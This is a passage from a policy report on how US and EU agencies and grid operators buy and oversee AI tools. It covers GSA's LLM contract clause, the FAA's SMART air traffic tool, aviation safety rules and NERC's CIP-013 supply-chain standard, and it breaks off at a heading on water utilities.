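- **Flow-down.** The main supplier must pass the clause on to subcontractors that work on the LLM and handle government data.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so staff could already have been using a degraded tool for some time. Zava, who writes about running AI in organisations, finds the terms on replacement models more useful in practice. Before a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the buyer run the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The government can also run its own automated tests on the deployed system. A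 supplier that resells another company's model has weaker duties. It must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor.

The suspension right is of little use to an operator that can't work without the tool. The 25% cap is also low for a control room. On a $2 million order, the operator could recover at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs, and restoring conventional controls might cost more.

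GSA reached this text after two drafts. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have applied to contracts for any AI capabilities. After industry objections, GSA narrowed the clause in June to LLMs that process government data. The June draft still applied its requirements to the whole supply chain, including companies with no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

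Suppliers objected most to being responsible for things they don't control. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, which sells a platform running other companies' models, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia raised the opposite concern, that a company publishing a model for anyone to download may never see government data or know who is using the model, so it couldn't comply with duties passed down to it. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called these flow-down duties unworkable and asked for a phased start.

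GSA accepted much of this. Under the final text, flow-down depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data, and the clause doesn't apply to AI that a supplier uses only internally, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The terms on foreign ownership and control no longer have to flow down to open-source components, or to fully open models whose code and training data are public. Models for which only the weights (the numbers that determine their outputs) are public don't get this exception. The distinction makes some sense, because a buyer can inspect much less of such a model.

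GSA went against the suppliers on suspension. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the performance problem, but the final text has no such limit. GSA also kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, questioned what that phrase means.

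Palantir's objection has some merit, since a reseller can't repair a model that another company trained. But if the reseller isn't responsible and the developer has no contract with the buyer, the operator carries the risk. An operator in that position should at least insist on seeing the developer's notices, as Zava suggests.

A more basic limit for infrastructure is that the clause covers only products in which an LLM is a material feature. It would protect a federal operator that ordered language-model agents like CAISO's through GSA, but not one that bought a solar forecast, a dosing model or a tool for scheduling generators, although those products are more likely to affect physical equipment. M-25-22 still requires testing and monitoring for them, but without the clause's reporting deadlines.

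An operator can copy the clause into a forecasting contract, with some changes. The duty to report degradation applies only when the product changes, so it doesn't cover drift. The operator's version should also require notice when the average error passes a stated level, whatever the cause. It should keep the side-by-side period for replacement models, and extend it if 30 days would miss the season that matters.

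### Example: a demand forecast at TVA

TVA publishes an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes how it checks proposals for their effect on safety or rights. An official at Bonneville or Western would start with the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, a downloadable spreadsheet.

Suppose TVA wants a trained model that forecasts hourly electricity demand for the next day. This example is hypothetical, but the steps would be the same for a real entry in the inventory. The official would first search the inventory for similar tools, since OMB tells agencies to reuse models, data and performance assessments where they can. An existing tool might make the purchase unnecessary or provide a baseline for judging bidders.

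The tool is covered AI because it learns from past demand. It isn't a common commercial product, so M-25-22 applies too. Whether it is high-impact depends on what TVA does with the output:

| Use of the forecast | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see it beside the existing forecast, which still sets the schedule | Not high-impact | It is not a principal basis for the decision |
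| Staff use it to decide which power stations to start | High-impact if errors could threaten supply | Human approval does not remove it from the category |
| Software uses it to send instructions directly to generators | High-impact | It determines actions on critical infrastructure |

The middle row takes the most judgement. TVA could argue that a bad forecast only costs money, because it keeps spare generation in reserve. The official can check this by comparing the reserve with the tool's worst errors. If the reserve were 1,500 megawatts, the argument would be reasonable if the largest error on past winter mornings were 600 megawatts, but not if it were 2,500. The comparison also has to cover extreme conditions. In December 2022, extreme cold raised demand and disabled power stations at the same time, and TVA had to cut off customers in rotation for the first time in its history. An error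 that the full reserve could cover might have been serious then.

If the official classifies the use as high-impact, the solicitation should disclose that and list the documents TVA will need. TVA could test each bidder's forecasts on data from cold mornings that it has withheld from the bidders. The contract would then give TVA quarterly evaluations, the right to return to an earlier version, and notice when errors exceed the agreed level. TVA would keep its existing forecast running so that it could safely stop using the new one. GSA's clause would apply only if TVA ordered the product through GSA and the product included a language model as a material feature, such as an assistant that explains the forecast to staff.

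The classification can change during the contract. If TVA first displayed the forecast on a screen and later connected it to the scheduling software, the model would be the same, but its earlier tests and impact assessment could become misleading to staff. OMB calls this a "significant modification". TVA would have to reassess the tool and classify the use again. The contract should require the supplier to support that work at a price agreed before the first award.

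## Buying AI for air traffic control

The FAA runs American air traffic control, buys the software for it and regulates its safety. Congress exempted the agency from most federal purchasing law in 1995, and since 1996 the FAA has bought under its own Acquisition Management System (AMS) instead of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Losing bidders complain to a dispute office within the FAA, not to the Government Accountability Office, which hears most other federal bid protests.

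The FAA's exemption from purchasing law does not extend to AI policy, so it is still bound by OMB's memos and by the AI policy that its parent, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), issued in August. The FAA can also include these duties in a tender. When it sought a data platform for its logistics centre, it required bidders to comply with federal AI policies, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA seeks data integration and AI analytics platform to modernize logistics operations*.

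### The decisions before a system enters service

An FAA chart shows five decisions in the life of a purchase:

1. The Concept and Requirements Definition Readiness Decision lets staff start work on a need they have identified.
2. The Investment Analysis Readiness Decision confirms that the requirements are clear enough to compare solutions.
3. The Initial Investment Decision selects a solution.
4. The Final Investment Decision commits the money and fixes the cost, schedule and requirements.
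5. The In-Service Decision authorises operational use.

AI-specific tests need to be in the requirements before the Final Investment Decision. Adding a month of shadow operation after that decision means reopening the contract, budget and schedule.

Guidelines from the FAA (2017) apply verification and validation to every phase. Verification checks the product against its specification, while validation checks that it does the job its users need. For example, a congestion forecast could meet its specified error limit but fail validation because it arrives too late for flow managers to reroute flights.

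Under the FAA's *Acquisition Management Policy* (2016), programme staff draft a readiness checklist for the In-Service Decision during investment analysis. In past programmes the FAA has run a new system at one or two sites first, and taken the In-Service Decision before installing it elsewhere. A limited launch without that decision is therefore not necessarily a breach, but a national launch without it would be harder to explain. The FAA's Acquisition Executive can approve waivers or tailor the process case by case, so an outsider can't tell from the rules alone which steps a product went through.

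### Safety reviews and software assurance

A separate safety process runs alongside these decisions. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) divides safety risk management into five steps: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. Staff then set safety targets and a monitoring plan, and an authorised official accepts the remaining risk.

One hazard of a tool that recommends routes is that it could direct too many flights into the same sector. Staff would estimate how bad this could be and how often it might happen. They might then require the Command Center, which manages traffic flow nationally, to check each recommendation against sector capacity. The monitoring plan could include comparing the tool's traffic predictions with actual traffic.

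The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) requires safety risk management only for purchases that could affect safety risk. The early judgement about what a product can affect is therefore important. If staff decide that a planning tool has no bearing on safety, the later steps no longer apply or become much lighter.

The supplier's largest task is usually software assurance. DO-278A, a standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA, sets out how to develop and check software for ground-based air traffic systems. It has six assurance levels, and a product's level depends on how much harm a failure could cause. By 2016, FAA purchasing policy already called for DO-278A on "software-intense systems". Appendices to the FAA's 2020 acquisition guidance cover how to analyse a product's compliance, who approves it and which documents the supplier must deliver.

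DO-278A assumes that engineers wrote down how the software should behave. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. At the higher levels, they also measure how much of the code the tests have run. This measure is useful for conventional software, because an untested branch could hide a fault. But a neural network usually performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test on a clear day could run nearly all its code without showing how it would behave in a thunderstorm. Engineers also can't trace any one of the model's millions of learned numbers to a requirement.

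Updates cause a similar problem. When engineers patch conventional software, they can usually work out which parts the change affects and retest only those. But retraining a model can change every number in it, so they have to retest the whole model. DO-278A still suits the software around the model, such as the data feeds, the display and the off switch.

| FAA step | Does it demand testing? | Does it demand a contingency mode? | Where AI fits badly |
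|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Yes, throughout the purchase | Only if the requirements include one | Average results can hide failures in rare conditions |
| Safety risk management | Yes, to show that safeguards work | Yes, if a hazard calls for one | Staff have little data on how often the model fails |
| DO-278A | Yes, and more at higher levels | It tests responses to abnormal inputs, not how the service continues | Tracing requirements to code, and measuring code coverage |
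| In-Service Decision | It checks that testing is complete | It checks that sites and staff are ready | It approves one version, which retraining may replace |

FAA facilities keep contingency plans for equipment outages. Such plans work best when a failure is obvious, as it was in 2023 when a single flight plan shut down automatic processing at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. A trained model can keep producing plausible recommendations after it has become unreliable, so someone has to decide in advance what level of error counts as an outage.

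### SMART, from contract to national use

In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year contract worth up to $875.9 million to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company. ASI beat two much larger rivals, Palantir and Thales, according to *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* (Pope, 2026). *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract covers two systems. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, predicts congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes. FMDS is to replace the software the FAA now uses to manage traffic flow.

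ASI also sells route-planning software to airlines, and SMART's recommendations can affect which flights the FAA delays. Nothing suggests that ASI favours its customers. Still, a contract like this should require ASI to keep the two businesses' data separate and let the FAA check whether some airlines bear more of the delays than others.

The FAA launched SMART in a limited mode on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" it and suggested that passengers might notice a difference by the following summer.

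Several people see a recommendation before it affects a flight. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

On 10 November, day 50 of a 90-day evaluation that began at launch, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic across the country. Lawmakers had understood that the evaluation would come before any national deployment. By then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That averages fewer than four rerouted flights a day. The figures don't show how many recommendations staff rejected or how the tool performed in the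 worst weather, and it had not yet been used through a winter storm season.

Members of Congress had already asked the FAA to stop. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) on 9 October, they asked whether the agency had taken an In-Service Decision, signed a safety risk document or waived any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation, and whether anyone recorded the recommendations that staff overrode. According to the letter, some front-line safety workers had only days' notice of the launch and others had none. The controllers' union also complained that it had no part in the tool's design or introduction (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in ATC Contractor ASI*).

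The FAA didn't answer the questions about testing and training in its November announcement. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive proof of validation. They also asked how air traffic control would continue if the software went down. The FAA may have followed its own process and kept the documents internal, but then nobody outside the agency can judge whether the tests were good enough.

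The contract's wording would help to settle this. Pope's account of the award gives the contract's price, length and purpose, but no clauses on acceptance tests, updates, incident reports or the right to suspend use. Anyone who wants to reuse the contract's terms could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, although ASI could ask the FAA to withhold commercial details.

### Is SMART high-impact AI?

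The FAA must apply OMB's minimum practices to SMART if it is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The lawmakers' letter treats SMART's high-impact status as nearly settled because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "traffic control systems".

The FAA can reasonably argue that this entry on the list doesn't cover SMART, because the entry concerns safety-critical functions and SMART plans traffic hours or days ahead. Local managers can reject its recommendations, and controllers separate the aircraft regardless of what it recommends. After a telecommunications failure grounded flights nationwide on 13 November, the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause and said that it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

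But human review is a weak defence if the Command Center and local managers accept almost everything SMART suggests, because its errors could then overload a sector. The statement that SMART isn't meant to improve safety doesn't address this risk, because it concerns the benefit the FAA hopes for, not the harm a mistake could do. The FAA also hasn't kept SMART fully separate from safety. At a hearing on the 2025 midair collision near Washington, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford brought up SMART when asked how the agency spaces out flights (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

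The second reading is more convincing, at least since November. Even if SMART's planning role keeps it off OMB's list, a tool that recommends routes across the whole country could easily have a significant effect on critical infrastructure. The September launch might have qualified for OMB's pilot exemption because it was small and time-limited. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the lawmakers called it a pilot project. But a system at all 22 centres is hard to describe as limited in scale. If the FAA disagrees with this reading, it can show how often managers reject the tool's recommendations.

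However it is classified, a tool bought to save time still needs a safety test. It can save time and fuel even as sector overloads become more common. An acceptance test could require that overloads don't increase during shadow operation, and count the savings only if the tool passes.

SMART's fallback may also get harder to maintain. For now, staff can ignore SMART and use the older flow management system. Graham (2026) reports in *FAA awards software and AI contract* that the contract includes what the FAA calls "the new technological backbone" of the Command Center. Once FMDS replaces the older system, the AI tool and the software behind it could both depend on ASI. The FAA would then need a fallback that ASI doesn't run.

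### The proposed stake in the supplier

In October, Politico reported that an internal document showed the FAA wanted to own part of ASI. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) explained that the agency had drafted investment terms and was negotiating a warrant, which would let the government buy shares at a preset price. The terms expire at the end of 2026. The two sides had not agreed when the news broke, and the FAA hadn't disclosed the size of the stake.

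A buyer has sensible reasons to want a stake in its supplier. The FAA is tying its traffic management to ASI, a fairly small company, for 12 years, and an owner may get earlier warning of financial trouble or a sale. But the FAA could get much of the same protection by contract, through rights to financial information, a say over any change of control, and a copy of the software held by a third party in case ASI fails.

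A warrant also gains value when the company does, and the FAA's decisions would affect ASI's value. Rejecting an update, suspending SMART or disclosing a serious incident could reduce it. This would matter even if everyone at the FAA acted honestly, because a doubtful test result is easier to accept when rejecting it costs money.

The FAA's structure makes the conflict worse because its Air Traffic Organization, which runs the service, and its Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which independently oversees the service's safety, both ultimately answer to the same Administrator. If the deal goes ahead, another part of government could hold the shares, and a reviewer from outside the FAA could sign off on SMART's acceptance tests. Neither step would remove the conflict completely, because the government would still profit from ASI's success.

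### European rules for changes and equipment

European Union law requires the authority that oversees an air navigation service provider to be independent of it. The main rules for providers are in Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since 2020. It regulates changes to the "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment that deliver the service. Putting AI recommendations on a controller's screen is such a change, even if the rest of the equipment stays the same.

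An air traffic control provider must notify its authority before changing its system. It must also complete a safety assessment that identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, shows that the changed system meets them and specifies what to monitor afterwards. The authority then decides whether to review the assessment, based on how severe the consequences could be and whether the safety argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A provider's first AI tool is a likely candidate for review because its safety argument may be complex or unfamiliar. If the authority does review the change, the provider can't put it into service without approval.

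Two other duties in the regulation affect purchasing directly. A provider must ensure that the systems it buys meet the applicable requirements, so its contract needs to require the supplier to hand over evidence that they do. It must also have contingency plans for serious degradation as well as complete interruption of all its services, which suits AI better than planning for outages alone. But the regulation doesn't set an error level at which staff must stop using a model.

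Regulation 2023/1768 adds rules for the equipment itself. How a product shows compliance depends on what it does:

| Equipment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Supports communication between controllers and pilots, or helps controllers separate aircraft | The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies it |
| Sends or receives signals for communication, navigation or surveillance | An approved design organisation declares that it complies |
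| Other covered equipment, such as flow management tools | The provider issues a statement of compliance, or an approved design organisation does |

A European version of SMART would probably belong in the last row. The provider might then have to sign for a model that another company trained. It could hardly do so responsibly without test results and a description of the training data, so it should ask for both in the tender. The UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU but never adopted the 2023 equipment rules, so NATS doesn't face this step.

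### Why the AI Act mostly stands aside

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses in infrastructure includes safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not for air traffic. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, including those in air traffic equipment. The requirements therefore reach suppliers only once the Commission and EASA have turned them into aviation rules.

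Some purchases by the same provider can still fall under the Act directly. A rostering tool that assigns shifts based on controllers' individual behaviour could be high-risk under the Act's employment category, even though it isn't used to direct aircraft.

In November 2025, EASA proposed a general framework for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems built with supervised or unsupervised machine learning that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. It sets out how to show that the data, the training process and the finished model are fit for their purpose, and that staff can understand and override the output. EASA planned a further proposal to adapt the framework to each area of aviation. Until EASA adopts rules for air traffic management, the safety assessment under Regulation 2017/373 remains the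 binding test.

The technical detail is to come from a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together, and it was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Unlike DO-278A, it requires developers to define the conditions in which the model should work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model separately from the code that runs it. The first edition is for models that stop learning before they enter service.

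A tender shouldn't require compliance with the draft EUROCAE and SAE standard, because the operator and the supplier could end up working from different versions. The operator can ask for the same evidence in its own words: the conditions the model is designed for, how much data supports each one, results on data the supplier never saw, and what the tool does outside those conditions. If EUROCAE and SAE publish the final standard during the contract, a clause agreed at the start can require the supplier to report where its product falls short of it.

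## Grid operators: what the supply-chain security standard requires of purchases

Private companies and local public bodies run most of the US grid, so the federal rules on AI purchasing don't apply to them. Their nearest equivalent to a binding purchasing rule is CIP-013, a standard on the cybersecurity of the equipment, software and services they buy. It doesn't cover whether an AI component works well, but its drafters had to decide how much control a regulator can have over a private operator's contracts. Anyone who wants a similar rule for AI faces the same decision.

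The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid. It can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, to write a standard on a given subject, but it can't write one itself. Industry representatives vote on NERC's drafts, and FERC then approves them or sends them back. An approved standard binds public and private operators, and the penalty for a violation can exceed $1 million a day.

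### Order 829 and its four objectives

In July 2016, FERC issued Order 829, which told NERC to write a supply-chain security standard within a year. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* points out that approval alone usually takes a full year. In a later order, FERC (2025) describes the threat: attackers have used suppliers to insert malicious software, tamper with hardware and gain remote access. Order 829 set four objectives:

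- **Software integrity.** Operators should be able to tell whether software or a patch has malicious code in it.
- **Remote access.** They should log and control every connection that a supplier makes to their systems.
- **Planning.** They should consider security risks when they plan a system, before they choose a product.
- **Procurement controls.** They should avoid suppliers that pose significant risks and products that fail minimum security criteria.

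NERC's board approved CIP-013 in August 2017, and FERC approved it in October 2018. The standard took effect in October 2020, more than four years after FERC ordered it. At that pace, an AI standard that FERC ordered today would not take effect until 2031.

### What the operator's plan must cover

CIP-013 applies to computer systems that operate the high-voltage grid and are rated high or medium impact, such as those in the main control centres of large operators. Operators rate their own systems as high, medium or low impact, using NERC's criteria for how much harm a system's loss or misuse could do.

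Requirement R1, in the original text of NERC's *Cyber Security*, calls for a written plan. While planning a purchase, the operator must identify the security risks of installing a supplier's product, or of moving from one supplier to another. Its buying process must then address six topics:

1. notice from the supplier of security incidents that affect its products or services
2. coordination between supplier and operator in responding to those incidents
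3. notice when a supplier's employee should no longer have access
4. disclosure of known vulnerabilities
5. a way to verify that software and patches are genuine and unaltered
6. controls on the supplier's remote access

A buyer of AI would want similar terms, but these cover only security. Suppose a supplier discovers that its demand-forecasting model becomes unreliable in extreme cold. This is neither a security incident nor a vulnerability in the usual sense, so an operator could follow R1 fully and still have no right to a warning. Checking that the model file is genuine wouldn't help either, because the fault is in the genuine model.

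The operator must carry out its plan (requirement R2), and a senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months (R3). An auditor reads the plan and looks for signs that staff use it, such as correspondence with suppliers, policies and working documents. NERC grades violations on four levels, from leaving one of the six topics out of the plan (the least serious) to having no plan (the most serious). *Cyber Security* (Rosemond, 2025), a presentation from the regional body that audits operators in Texas, lists R1 and R2 as areas of focus.

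### Contract terms fall outside the audit

The standard's central weakness as a purchasing rule is that a note under R2 excludes from its scope both "the actual terms and conditions of a procurement contract" and whether the supplier keeps to them.

For example, an operator's plan might require staff to ask suppliers to report security incidents within 24 hours. If a supplier refuses, and the operator buys the product anyway and files the emails, the operator has probably complied. According to the drafters' explanation in NERC's standard, an operator may not be able to get a particular term, and failing to get it doesn't count as failing to carry out the plan.

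R2 leaves out the supplier's performance partly for legal reasons. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, but not over the companies that sell to them. In Order 829, FERC therefore told NERC not to place duties directly on suppliers. It also ruled out forcing operators to reopen existing contracts. The omission follows fairly naturally from these limits, since NERC could otherwise fine an operator because its supplier broke a promise.

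The standard also leaves out contract terms, probably because of suppliers' bargaining power. A handful of companies sell most of the software for large grid control rooms, and a strict rule could leave a small utility with no product it could lawfully buy. The limit on FERC's authority doesn't explain the omission, because a rule that operators may buy control software only under a contract with an incident-notice clause would bind the operator, not the supplier.

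An AI standard that copied this approach would have the same weakness. Auditors would check that the operator had a process for asking about test results, so an operator could pass even if its supplier refused to provide any.

### What FERC found missing

In 2023, FERC's auditors reported gaps in operators' plans. In Order 912, issued in September 2025, FERC concluded that plans meeting the existing standard were insufficient and told NERC to strengthen the standard.

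The standard allowed an operator to assess a product when buying it, store it for years and install it without reassessing it. It didn't require a new assessment during a long contract either, even if another company had bought the supplier. FERC also found that the standard didn't ensure consistent, timely responses to the risks operators identified. And it left out most protections for "protected cyber assets", devices that don't run the grid but share a protected network with systems that do. An attacker who compromised one of these devices could use it to attack the control system from inside the network.

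FERC had also proposed requiring operators to check whether the information suppliers gave them was complete and accurate. Operators often collect this information with questionnaires. The North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard one so that suppliers don't have to answer different questions from every customer. FERC reports that nobody at its workshop or in written comments disputed the risk of relying on suppliers' answers alone, but many opposed a duty to check them. They asked what evidence would satisfy an auditor, and pointed to the cost of outside audits and operators' lack of leverage over suppliers. FERC dropped the requirement and encouraged operators to check voluntarily.

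Those objections are weaker for some claims about AI. A utility can't easily find out how securely a supplier writes its code, but it can run a forecasting model on last winter's data and measure the errors. An auditor could then ask for the results.

Several commenters preferred a central library of supplier information, and FERC encouraged NERC to consider one. This would work well for facts that are the same for every customer, such as who owns the supplier or where it stores data. It would help less with judging a product's accuracy, because a solar forecasting tool that performs well in Arizona may do badly in Maine. The library could still record faults that other operators had found.

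### The proposed CIP-013-4

NERC responded with a draft, CIP-013-4. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the main changes as they stood on 30 April. The changes don't mention AI, but the right-hand column of this table applies them to it.

| Gap in CIP-013 | Proposed addition | Likely effect on an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Old assessments at installation | A new assessment if the last one is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 for medium | Little, because a model can change many times in 24 months |
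| No reassessment during the contract | Periodic reassessment after installation, at intervals the operator sets | The operator could choose to reassess every new model version |
| No consistent follow-up | A process to document, track and respond to risks | The operator would have a record of known risks, but might not fix them |
| Other devices on the protected network | The standard would cover them | A forecasting server on that network would come under the standard, but a cloud service outside it might not |

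The 36-month limit matches what Bonneville, the federal power seller, told FERC it could manage. Other operators and suppliers mostly wanted to set their own triggers, such as a merger or a newly discovered vulnerability. The draft allows both. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains that an assessment prompted by such an event restarts the 24- or 36-month clock.

According to the same document, operators assess each product rather than each device. If an operator buys ten relays with the same hardware and firmware, one assessment covers them all. It is less clear whether a product remains the same when its supplier retrains a model but leaves the surrounding software unchanged. An operator can settle this in its own plan by treating each retrained model as a new product.

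NERC would also apply the periodic reassessments to products bought before CIP-013 existed. But in Order 912, FERC declined to require any specific response when an operator finds a risk in an existing contract. The operator follows its own plan, which must at least include documenting and tracking the risk. Johnson's list of changes doesn't mention the note that excludes contract terms, so a drafter should check whether that note remains in the final text.

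The draft isn't in force. NERC planned the first comment period and ballot for 26 May to 9 July 2026. *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, a page from Fortress Information Security, which sells supply-chain security services, describes the draft as being at that stage. NERC's deadline is 21 May 2027. Even if FERC approved the standard that day, the proposed 18-month transition would keep it from taking effect until 1 January 2029.

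Until then, operators work under earlier versions. CIP-013-2 extended the standard to systems that control electronic and physical access to protected equipment. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised security standards that accommodate virtualisation, where one physical machine runs several virtual computers. NERC now treats CIP-013-3 as the current version. A version can take effect long after it is approved, so an operator should confirm which one applies on the day it signs a contract.

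A separate federal measure concerns where equipment comes from. *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes an order of 26 August that declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment at 69 kilovolts and above. The order also covers software and suppliers' remote access. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* reports that the order doesn't exempt equipment already installed, and that the Department of Energy was still asking in September how to define "foreign-produced". The definition could matter to an operator whose American supplier builds its product on a Chinese AI model.

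### How NERC's rules treat AI

Some AI components fall outside CIP-013. NERC counts a device as part of a grid control system only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. Software that adjusts generators automatically would meet that test. Software that forecasts demand a day ahead probably wouldn't, although a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power the next morning.

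Other systems fall outside CIP-013 because their operators rate themselves as low impact. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes an October staff report on that year's audits. Auditors found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' power plants from one point. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated itself low. An AI tool at that control point could therefore have influenced a large amount of generation without any operator having to assess the tool's supplier.

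The same audits found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by NERC's security standards. Operators generally controlled these tools but managed their access in different ways. The auditors raised this under CIP-004, which governs who may use protected systems and information. They were concerned about what the tools could access, not whether their output was correct.

Updates are another gap. CIP-010 requires operators to record the configuration of protected systems and authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model, and so change the recommendation on an operator's screen, without altering the recorded configuration. The supplier might also switch on a new AI feature in a product the utility has already approved. Either change could bypass the utility's approval process. A contract can close this gap by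 requiring notice before any change to the model, even if the version number stays the same.

NERC's guidance adds little about AI. Its *Supply Chain Procurement Language* (December 2025), a non-binding guideline, covers AI in a short paragraph along with cloud services and other shared tools. It advises operators to review their contracts regularly, because wording for older technology may miss newer risks. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also non-binding.

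Some of the guideline's general advice suits AI well. It recommends against buying without a contract, such as on a company credit card. An engineer could easily subscribe to an AI service that way. It also suggests reviewing terms when a product changes, when another company acquires the supplier, and before a contract renews automatically. An operator could add the release of a new model to that list.

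### The EU's electricity code

The EU has a comparable rule, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, a network code on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows that has been in force since June 2024. It uses the term "high-impact entities" for operators whose systems could disrupt those flows if attacked, and "critical-impact entities" for the most serious cases. These labels are unrelated to OMB's term "high-impact AI".

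Under the code, Europe's transmission operators jointly develop non-binding purchasing recommendations for both groups. The code's supply-chain controls, however, go further than CIP-013. When operators sign contracts, they must take into account a set of security terms, including three that are not in R1: the right to audit how the supplier develops its product, security updates for the life of the product, and a requirement that the supplier pass the security terms on to its subcontractors.

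Critical-impact operators must also verify during the purchase that products for their most important systems meet the security specification. They can use a European security certificate or organise their own checks. This requirement is close to the duty that FERC abandoned in Order 912. The EU is better placed to demand it because its Cyber Resilience Act also places security duties directly on the makers of digital products. American operators have to negotiate for the same cooperation from makers.

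The EU controls cover only purchases that start at least six months after their adoption, so there is little evidence yet on whether operators can get the terms they ask for. The controls also concern cybersecurity, so a European operator would have to add its own accuracy requirements for AI components.

### An AI version of R1

The draft below is an exercise, not a proposal from FERC or NERC. It would drop the 15-minute limit and apply to any AI component if staff or software use its output to operate the high-voltage grid. Most of the duties fall on the operator so that an auditor can check them without the supplier's cooperation.

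| Draft requirement | Could FERC order it now? |
|---|---|
| **Testing.** Before relying on an AI component, the operator shall test it on data from its own system that the supplier has not seen, including data from extreme conditions. It shall set the pass mark in advance and repeat the test before using a changed model. | Yes, where errors could threaten reliable operation |
| **Incident notice.** The operator shall buy an AI component only under a contract that requires the supplier to report known faults and planned model changes by a stated deadline. | Probably, but the standard could not keep R2's exclusion of contract terms |
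| **Fallback.** The operator shall keep a way to run the grid without the AI component, and staff shall practise using it at least once a year. | Yes, where losing the component could threaten reliable operation |
| **Supplier reports.** The supplier shall report serious faults directly to NERC. | No, because FERC's reliability authority does not cover suppliers |
| **Local lines.** The operator shall apply the same rules to AI on its local distribution network. | No, because the statute excludes local distribution; a state could act instead |

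FERC could order NERC to develop a standard on the subject, but NERC would still draft the wording and put it to a vote.

The condition about reliable operation matters because section 215 is aimed at preventing instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid and cascading failures. A forecasting error that only makes electricity more expensive would be hard to regulate under it. But NERC's existing standards support the case for the testing and fallback duties. TOP-010 already requires operators to have a process for dealing with poor-quality data and analysis in real-time assessments of the grid, and another standard requires backup control centres.

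The pass mark would be the most contested part of the testing duty. NERC could require each operator to show that the reserve power it normally holds would cover the largest error in the test. If operators could choose any figure, some would choose one that their current supplier already met. A single national figure in megawatts would not work, because an error that is trivial in Texas could be serious on a small isolated grid.

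One objection to the incident-notice clause would be that operators have too little leverage to make suppliers accept it. NERC could allow an exception if a senior manager records that no suitable supplier would accept the clause and the operator tests the component more often to compensate. Auditors could then count the exceptions. If dozens of operators had recorded the same supplier's refusal, NERC would know which supplier was the problem, and the operators could negotiate with it together.

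FERC has repeatedly declined to make operators renegotiate existing contracts, so the notice clause would apply only to new purchases and renewals. The testing and fallback duties could apply sooner to AI already in control rooms, because whatever its contract says, an operator can compare forecasts with what happened or practise working without the forecasts.

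## Water utilities: funding conditions and certified products

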